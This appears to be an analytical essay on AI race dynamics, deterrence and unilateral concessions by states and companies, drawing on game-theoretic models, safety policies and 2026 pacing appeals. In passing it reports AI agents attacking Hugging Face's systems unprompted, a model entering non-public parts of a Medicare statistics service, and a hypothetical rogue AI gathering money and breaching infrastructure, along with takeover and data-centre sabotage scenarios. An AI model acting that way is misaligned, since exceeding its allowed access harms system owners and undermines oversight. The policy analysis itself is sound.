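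Economic dominance alone probably wouldn't be decisive. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet little power to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a poorer state can win if it cares more about the issue.

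Fearon's argument covers invasion and other threats to a nuclear state's vital interests. He accepts that AI could help the leading state defeat states without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear rival considers less than vital. For example, China might use AI-improved targeting to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An American concession could therefore put Taiwan in greater danger even if it left the United States secure.

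A second-strike capability can protect a state that has fallen behind in AI, but an AI developer that has lost its customers has no such protection.

### When leaders believe it anyway

Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, governments might act as if one could. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can do. Pimpale predicts that frightened states would enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, before anyone had built the systems they feared. They might also attack the rival's AI programme while they still could.

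Hendrycks and colleagues think states will act to disable any project that threatens to give a rival a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state could begin with spying, then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with a model, then hack the power or cooling systems of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Defence would be difficult because data centres above ground can't survive modern missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. As precedents for preventive attack, they note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases support the sceptics at least as well.

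*Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at opposite extremes on the likelihood of preventive conflict. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues titled their 2025 article "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't". *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, analyses what would push a state towards such an attack. Discussing a later version of that paper, the newsletter Import AI emphasises that an attack becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI.

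Other RAND researchers give specific reasons for doubt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy them and put the technology to better use.

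A model in *Demonstrating Restraint* helps to locate the disagreement. If an attack would certainly end the threat, a state holds back as long as

chance that the rival would exploit a decisive advantage ≤ cost of war ÷ loss from being exploited

The state may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the rival will get it, or that the rival would use it. If it gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. If war would be a fifth as bad as losing its sovereignty, the threshold for attacking is 20%, so the state holds back. If it raises each estimate to 70%, the combined chance is 34%, and it attacks. But if the attack has only a 50% chance of ending the threat, the threshold doubles to 40% and the state holds back again.

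The two camps also have different actions in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues include hacking and secret tampering, while Burdette and his co-authors are mainly concerned with military force. Suppose attempting covert sabotage would harm a state 1% as much as losing its sovereignty, and the attempt has a 10% chance of working. The threshold is then 10%, so even the less worried state in the example would try it. Sabotage therefore seems fairly likely and war much less so, although Mueller notes that attacks small enough to deny may also achieve little.

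### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would be decisive, but conclude that a state should still not race to build it, for three reasons. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack. If the developer lost control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's military, that AI would threaten the developer as well. And if the developer kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI to overpower their own democracy.

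Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could avoid the risk of attack and find none of them reassuring. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep the project secret, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be close, and the state couldn't count on winning it.

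Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, the same pattern that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust" and that GRIT was designed for. This doesn't make it safe for a state to stop alone, because a rival that continues may gain the same decisive weapon. Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend an agreement that each side can verify.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps raises a different objection to going slowly. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed is also dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, a long pause could prolong the uncertainty, but a concession that lets rivals see more of what a state has would reduce it.

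### How much each view lets a leader give up

If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months is decisive, no delay is safe once AI does most AI research. An earlier pause is less risky because, in Gan's model, the leader gradually regains what it lost. But to pause in time, a government would have to recognise that AI was about to start doing most AI research.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. But if states can disable a rival's AI project, as their own theory holds, a state that has paused can still stop one that has not. The threat of sabotage would then protect the state that paused, somewhat as second-strike capability did in Osgood's plan, and a pause of a few months could be safe. This works only while that state can monitor its rival's project and sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid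 Extinction* suggests that both are probably possible now, because the most advanced models require many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view also suggests that the leader could safely give up a few months of its lead, at least while progress is gradual. A rival would need longer than that to build and deploy most of the systems that threaten a nuclear arsenal, and the leader would have warning of many of them. Under Pimpale's mid-2030s forecast, the leader could give up a similar amount of time today, but less as the date approaches.

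If Fearon is right, a state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal could give up many months in the race, and even let a rival overtake it, without risking conquest. It would still lose markets and influence, and perhaps some ability to protect its allies. His view is the most convincing for a race that unfolds over years, but it is weaker for a sudden acceleration because some of his countermeasures would take too long to build.

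The United States probably has more room for concessions than China on all but the first of these views. It has a larger nuclear force, and its submarines can sail directly into the open ocean from both coasts. It could make a concession safer by first fixing weaknesses in its nuclear command networks. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a related strategy for the period before AGI, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down.

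## When one company slows down and its competitors do not

An AI company has no second-strike capability to fall back on, and the gap between it and its competitors may be only weeks. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much danger one company could remove by slowing down alone, compared with a rule that slows every company.

### Why each company goes too fast

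In the model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research and keep to that share throughout the takeoff period. If all three choose 50%, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Slower capability research gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

A company's expected payoff is

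chance of no catastrophe × discount for later arrival × (3 × chance of winning the prize + 1)

The prize, commercial leadership, is worth 3 units, and each company has 1 more unit that it keeps regardless of who wins. A catastrophe caused by any of them leaves all three with nothing. Arriving first helps but does not guarantee the prize. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

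Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−hazard), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. For small risks, hazard and probability are almost the same.

Suppose the three companies are level and one considers arriving a month later. It would lose two things:

- **Earlier income:** 0.25% of its expected payoff, from a discount rate of 3% a year.
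- **Better odds:** a month's head start is worth about 1.7 percentage points of its chance of winning. Multiplied by 3 units, that is 0.05 units, or 2.5% of the 2 units it expects if there is no catastrophe.

The total is 2.75%, so the company accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 2.75%. Each company causes a third of the industry's hazard. If all three delayed by a month, the hazard would therefore have to fall by

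3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

before any one of them would choose to delay. Gan rounds this to 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three companies arrive a month later, and their odds of arriving first don't change. They lose only the 0.25% from later income, so they gain from another month of delay as long as it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%. Without the rule, a racing company needs a reduction 33 times as large.

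Two problems cause the difference. When a company lowers the danger, it protects three companies' profits but counts only its own. That alone would triple the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points. The companies as a group gain nothing from this contest, because each can improve its odds of winning only by reducing the others' odds.

Under the common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, each company nearly halts capability research, spending only 0.06% of its compute on it. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

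### What one company achieves alone

Gan calculates what happens if one company cuts its research and the other two respond in their own interest. The last column below applies the payoff formula to those results.

| One company cuts research from 50% to | Its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | If all three made the same cut | Change in its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −2% |
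| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −4% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −21% |

A company that slows down alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the risk reduction that the same cut would achieve if every company had to make it. Most of that reduction comes directly from the company's own slower research. If one company almost stopped and its rivals carried on at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61%. The rivals' response to the slowdown would lower it by only another four percentage points.

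More encouragingly, the company itself loses little by slowing down. When it cuts its research to 10%, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 19%, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to 32%, and the two effects almost cancel out. It would lose almost nothing from a much smaller cut, because a small change from its most profitable speed barely reduces its profit. This fits Osgood's advice to begin with small steps.

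When one company slows down, its rivals gain far more than it loses. Each rival's expected payoff rises by about 40% if the company cuts to 10%, and more than doubles if it almost stops. A board that cares about its company's rank as well as its profits would find this hard to accept. The company's small loss also depends on the assumed level of danger. If the danger were smaller and the competition just as strong, the company would give up the same chance of winning for a smaller gain in safety.

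A company that cuts research from 50% to 10% of its compute frees 40% for other uses. In the model, it uses that compute to serve customers, but the formula leaves out what it could earn from doing so. The formula could therefore overstate what the company loses by slowing down.

### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

When one company slows down, the others have a better chance of winning the prize. This gives them a reason to speed up, because an extra month's head start now improves their odds by more. But they also have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down.

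For a small cut by one of several level companies, the rivals slow down if the prize makes up more than this share of the industry's total value:

(number of companies − 2) ÷ (number of companies − 1)

The threshold is 50% with three companies, 67% with four and 75% with five. With two companies, the rival always slows down. Gan assumes three companies and a prize worth exactly half of the total, which is right at the threshold, so a very small cut produces no response.

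A larger prize makes rivals race harder to begin with, but it also makes them more likely to slow down once a competitor has dropped back, because they then have more to protect. Neither reaction is reciprocation in Osgood's sense, because the rivals are only adjusting to a weaker competitor and do not trust it any more than before.

In the model, each company picks one speed and keeps it, so the model cannot be used to test whether competitors would slow down in response to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, and at some levels of danger they can sustain a slower pace together. Gan expects that a shared promise to slow down would fail without enforcement. At the common rule's pace, a company that broke its promise would gain 2.75% for each month it saved and add less than 0.1% to the hazard.

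### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured how strongly a head start affects an AI company's chance of commercial leadership. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and the 8.3% threshold therefore depends on that assumption. In the model, however, impatience and shared danger alone could not explain such fast research, since they would justify a threshold of only 0.75%.

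Changing one assumption at a time changes the race a great deal:

| Assumption | Research share when all race | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as strong | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as strong | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

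Halving the strength of the contest lowers the danger more than having one company almost stop. Reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter has a similar effect, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 49%. This supports making losing less painful, as with the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled, over slowing down.

The results also depend on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing companies would accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 1.7%, which is seven times the common rule's threshold instead of 33 times. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 4%. If the full-speed chance were below about 12%, or the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, companies would not settle on 50% however strong the contest.

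The exact thresholds therefore deserve little confidence. There is stronger support for the finding that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because when three companies are equally dangerous, two thirds of the danger comes from the other two.

### Publishing everything

In one version of the model, the race disappears without any limit on speed. Every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so all three work from the same knowledge and arrive together. Each company's research also brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion. A company that weighs earlier arrival against greater danger for itself therefore makes the same choice as the industry would, and research slows to the pace it would have under the common rule.

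In practice, publishing research would have three shortcomings. If a company published after a delay, it would keep a head start for that long, which would bring back some of the competition. If it kept some research private, it would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals would also read whatever it published.

The last problem is serious for a country that wants to keep its lead. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, most of the follower's progress already came from the leader's knowledge, and immediate publication would give the follower the rest of that knowledge. If American companies published immediately to stop racing each other, the United States would lose much of the time it could pause while keeping its lead. Publication is also a poor unilateral concession, because a company that published alone would help its competitors while they kept their findings secret.

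### Earlier promises to pause

Companies had promised to stop under certain conditions well before 2026. In 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed a voluntary commitment on AI safety. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying leading companies had agreed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. But each company would publish its own account of how it measured those risks, so it could largely decide when the promise applied.

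Anthropic gradually relaxed the promise it made in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. This applied whatever its competitors did, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards disaster.

The October 2024 version added a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, a third version dropped the general promise to pause alone. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

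Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

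Both exceptions assume that another dangerous system adds little risk once a competitor has built one. That is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal needs only one unprotected model. It is less convincing for loss of control, because each company that trains a powerful model adds a separate chance of failure. Anthropic's 2026 condition fits the race models better than its original promise did, since a clear leader can devote the most to safety. But companies rarely agree about who is leading or by how much, so the condition may seldom apply.

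### The September 2026 appeals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous AI might behave. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone telling them to. He thought a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

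Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators** would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Companies in democratic countries** would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. He made this conditional on coordination across the industry, some of which would need government support.
3. **Democratic governments** would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

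Anthropic's unilateral offer therefore exposed it to inspection but did not slow it down, because every step that limited speed depended on others. Amodei said that with coordinated pacing, companies would have time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, and the United States would keep its lead.

Before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within a day of the essay's publication, Altman promised to give evaluators the same access. He matched a unilateral step quickly, although OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

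Altman followed with a longer post, which Kanchwala quotes at length in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. OpenAI was already preparing "safety cases", or written arguments that a step is safe, before training runs that it expected to make its best models much more capable. He accepted that such measures would slow OpenAI down, but added that pacing did not mean stopping. International coordination was the clearest area where he wanted the government's help.

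Altman's offer therefore depended less on other companies than Amodei's did. But he named no speed or length of delay, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had slowed down.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only "Dario is right." He offered nothing on xAI's behalf and set no conditions. Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that he gave up nothing by posting this.

### Anthropic's delays

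Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits, and announced that the company would begin to follow some of its principles voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, lists several steps:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make later models more capable.
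- It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready.
- It delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and temporarily stopped general releases of new ones.

Anthropic took these steps without requiring its competitors to match them. The waiting period is close to GRIT in form because it is small and specific, Anthropic announced it publicly, and Amodei said it could become longer. However, he did not tie its length to what competitors do. He disclosed the training delay only after it had begun, whereas Osgood wanted each step announced beforehand.

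Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks after two otherwise level rivals lowers a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. These descriptions can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of a typical lead, but a lead that small is worth little unless the race is much closer to winner-take-all than Gan assumes.

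The waiting period is a smaller sacrifice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case in which six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with older models. The Straits Times reports that the evaluator METR found AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Even if the company lost all AI help for 14 days, it would fall only about a week behind. Six waits would therefore delay it by six weeks at most, although AI's contribution will probably grow.

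Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much he thinks competition limits a single company. It also fits Gan's result that companies will accept far more delay together than separately.

A longer wait may not be safer if rivals don't adopt it. In Gan's simulations of a leader and a follower, a leader that let only older models assist its research raised the total danger. Two weeks would have a much smaller effect, but the same problem could appear if only Anthropic extended the wait.

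### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, two weeks after he had rejected the idea of pacing. The other signatories were the leaders of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan's paper, the Accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyber security and biological and chemical threats.
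2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text allows for the steps to become law later. It does not require companies to publish their audit results, and it does not mention the speed of development.

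The Accord therefore applied Amodei's first step across the industry but left out the speed limits in his second. Gan expects it not to change how fast companies race, since each still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could make development safer by pushing companies to do more safety research. But if all three companies in the model raised safety's share of their compute from 5% to 25%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety research.

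This may be too pessimistic about audits. In the model, safety research makes speed less dangerous, so companies speed up, as some drivers do when they have better brakes. But an auditor that found a serious problem could lead a company to hold back an AI model. The Accord doesn't require the company to do so, however, and outsiders might not learn of the finding.

A rule on speed would probably need government involvement. Competitors could break competition law by agreeing to limit their development. Constantin reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that companies could at least discuss safety. The European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. A company that slows down alone avoids this problem, which is one practical advantage of a unilateral concession.

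### Whether the appeals are self-interested

Anthropic had commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his appeal. If all companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf also doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

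Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also asks for legislation and wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government. His request for legislation answers part of Karpf's objection, since a company that only wanted to police itself would have little reason to ask for binding rules.

A company's self-interest in a common rule is also weak evidence against the rule. The rule in Gan's model more than triples every company's expected payoff, because the companies are much more likely to survive to collect it. Even a selfish company would support the rule if it believed the danger was this high. Willingness to accept a loss that competitors do not share would distinguish a sincere appeal from an opportunistic one. Anthropic's training delay shows this willingness to a modest extent, but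 its call for a coordinated slowdown does not.

Investors put pressure on companies not to slow down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. AI shares fell after the September appeals. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale, which would relieve some of the investor pressure. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November and announced its delays less than two weeks later. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times, so the announcement did not cause an immediate sell-off.

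Other critics think the companies are offering far too little. Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop the car. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

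He argues for staying at the front because a leading company can start a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic for that reason, and the companies they turned down become interested in the practice too. Gan's model doesn't include this mechanism. If the mechanism is strong, one company's restraint could achieve more than the model predicts. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is an example, but evaluators slow a company down only a little, and competition for staff may be less effective at spreading measures that slow it down more.

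Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which pushes its competitors to race too. Amodei concedes most of this. He writes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could slow down until it was level with its competitors and keep some of its influence over them.

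## Concessions that give up little capability

Anthropic's waiting period and training delay cost it time. Other concessions expose a developer to inspection or limit how it may use its AI, but hardly slow it down. Osgood's rules suggest four tests for a first step:

- **Capability lost:** how much the step slows or weakens the side that takes it.
- **Help to the rival:** how much the rival gains in capability from it.
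- **Checkable:** whether the rival can confirm that the step happened.
- **Reversible:** whether the side that took it can go back.

A concession can help the rival build its own capability. This was hardly a concern with nuclear cuts, because the Soviet Union learned nothing about making weapons when the United States scrapped a warhead. It matters more in AI because several of the concessions that give up the least capability consist of sharing information, which the rival keeps even if it gives nothing in return.

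These scores are rough judgments:

| Step | Capability lost | Help to the rival | Checkable | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Little | Little to moderate | Yes, except for what stays secret | No |
| Report dangerous incidents | Little | Little, but may expose weaknesses | Only the incidents reported | No |
| Admit outside evaluators | Little | Little | Yes, if the rival trusts them | Yes |
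| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | None | None | Hardly | Yes, even in secret |
| Set up a hotline | None | Very little | Only in use | Yes |
| Write respect for sovereignty into AI models' rules | Little | None | The text, but not the model | Yes, even in secret |
| Pass laws that restrict AI-enabled attacks | None | None | Yes | Slowly |
| Place AI chips in escrow abroad | None unless forfeited | Little | Yes | Only on agreed terms |
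| Share discoveries in return for restraint | Some advantage, no speed | A lot | Partly | No |
| Pause briefly or limit compute | Some research time | None directly | Partly | Speed yes, lost time no |

### Safety research and incident reports

Publishing a safety technique, unlike pausing alone, can also make rivals' AI less dangerous, because rivals can use the technique too. Publishing slows the developer little because it has already done the research.

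However, some safety findings also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to make models follow their rules, but it also makes the models more useful to customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that in some areas, working out how to test for a dangerous capability is close to working out how to build it. Carnegie suggests that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably worth sharing even with an adversary.

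Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much help to a rival is acceptable. Take an even, winner-take-all race in which a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Suppose that a shared technique cuts the risk from the rival's AI by a quarter, from 15% to 11.25%:

- **Benefit:** the rival wins half the time, so the benefit is 0.5 × 0.0375 × 3 = 0.056.
- **Cost:** each 0.01 of lead that the rival gains lowers the sharing state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, which costs it 0.018.

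The state therefore gains by sharing the technique if doing so shrinks its lead by no more than about 0.03. A lone pause in the same model shrinks the lead by 0.15, five times as much. If a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good, the limit for sharing falls to about 0.01.

This calculation assumes that the rival uses the technique to make its AI safer. In Gan's model of competing companies, better safety research also led the companies to speed up, which cancelled part of the benefit.

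RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious than the Carnegie Endowment. It accepts that the United States may want to make its competitor safer, as it did when it discussed permissive action links with the Soviet Union. But it suggests that incident reports and procedures for managing risk may be safer to discuss than technical work, because they are less likely to advance Chinese AI.

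An incident report describes what went wrong, such as an AI system escaping its limits or a thief copying a model. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Other developers who read such a report can check their own systems for the same fault.

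The company that reports a fault bears most of the risk. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that disclosure can make everyone safer, but may also show attackers where the discloser is vulnerable. A company can reduce this risk by fixing the fault before reporting it, although a long delay makes the warning less useful.

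According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), California and New York already require developers to report serious incidents, in New York within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. Filing a report that the law already requires is hardly a concession, so a company or government would have to go further, for example by sending the details to foreign developers who might have the same problem.

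### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can examine material that a company could not safely publish, then publish only its conclusions. Rivals learn how dangerous the company's AI is without learning how to build it.

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, the company has let outside groups test unfinished models before release, usually for a particular danger such as hacking or deception. The evaluator METR went further in early 2026 in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out an answer.

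METR has also shown how an evaluator can handle confidential information. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence readers couldn't see.

*An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic would carry out Amodei's promise on evaluators. Six METR staff received employee-like access, which Anthropic compared to that of examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

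OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays to publication. A delay may matter more than a redaction, because a report that arrives two months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

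This is the best first step for a company. It takes some staff time but gives competitors little technical help, and the company can end it. Competitors would probably notice if it did, so it would be harder to backslide in secret. The step also prompted a response from OpenAI.

The arrangement would work less well between countries. Beijing has little reason to trust an American organisation that American companies invited in, and an evaluator can't rule out secret projects. But China could reciprocate with a different kind of concession. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. The lab could let foreign scientists examine how it runs those tests.

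### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed to this in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the joint statement may have been a late response to a unilateral step. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that negotiating the statement took more than a year, partly because China is sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

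The promise not to let AI decide whether to start a nuclear war required giving up little capability, because few people want AI to make that decision. The promise is also almost impossible to check, because an inspector would have to examine the software that controls nuclear weapons, which is among the most secret in the world, and a government could change it after the inspector left.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that AI should not be allowed to take major military actions by itself. This could give up more capability than the nuclear promise, because an AI system may respond to an incoming drone or missile faster than a person can. Each government could exempt such cases by deciding that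 they are not "major".

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Osgood would have advised against combining a conciliatory step with a hostile one. The two leaders reached their understanding anyway, so pressure does not always prevent cooperation when neither side has to give up much.

### Hotlines and warnings

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They describe the channel in nearly the same words, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

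Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes a case where such a channel could matter. An AI system is gathering money on stock markets and trying to enter the networks of critical infrastructure, and the two countries have only minutes to stop it together. A warning could also prevent a mistaken response. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, a government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

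EconoTimes reports that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. GCSP suggests incidents the channel could cover, including the theft of a model, a harmful cyberattack by an autonomous system and a significant loss of control.

Setting up a hotline does not ensure that anyone will answer it. The United States and China have had a hotline since 1998 and a direct military link since 2008. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China left the military link unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. After the Pelosi visit, it also cancelled related military talks to show its displeasure. China treated communication as a favour it could withdraw, so a hotline may be least reliable during political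 crises, when it is most needed.

A government could make a stronger unilateral concession by promising to report its own dangerous AI incidents whether or not its rival did the same. It would have to admit failures at awkward moments, but its reports could leave out how its AI works. The rival could check the warnings it received, but might never learn about incidents the government kept quiet.

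### Promises to respect other states' sovereignty

A country that fears conquest may care more about how its rival will use powerful AI than about which side builds it first. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents where developers set out how their AI should behave. Developers could then train their models to refuse to help with attacks that would destroy another state's independence. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty.

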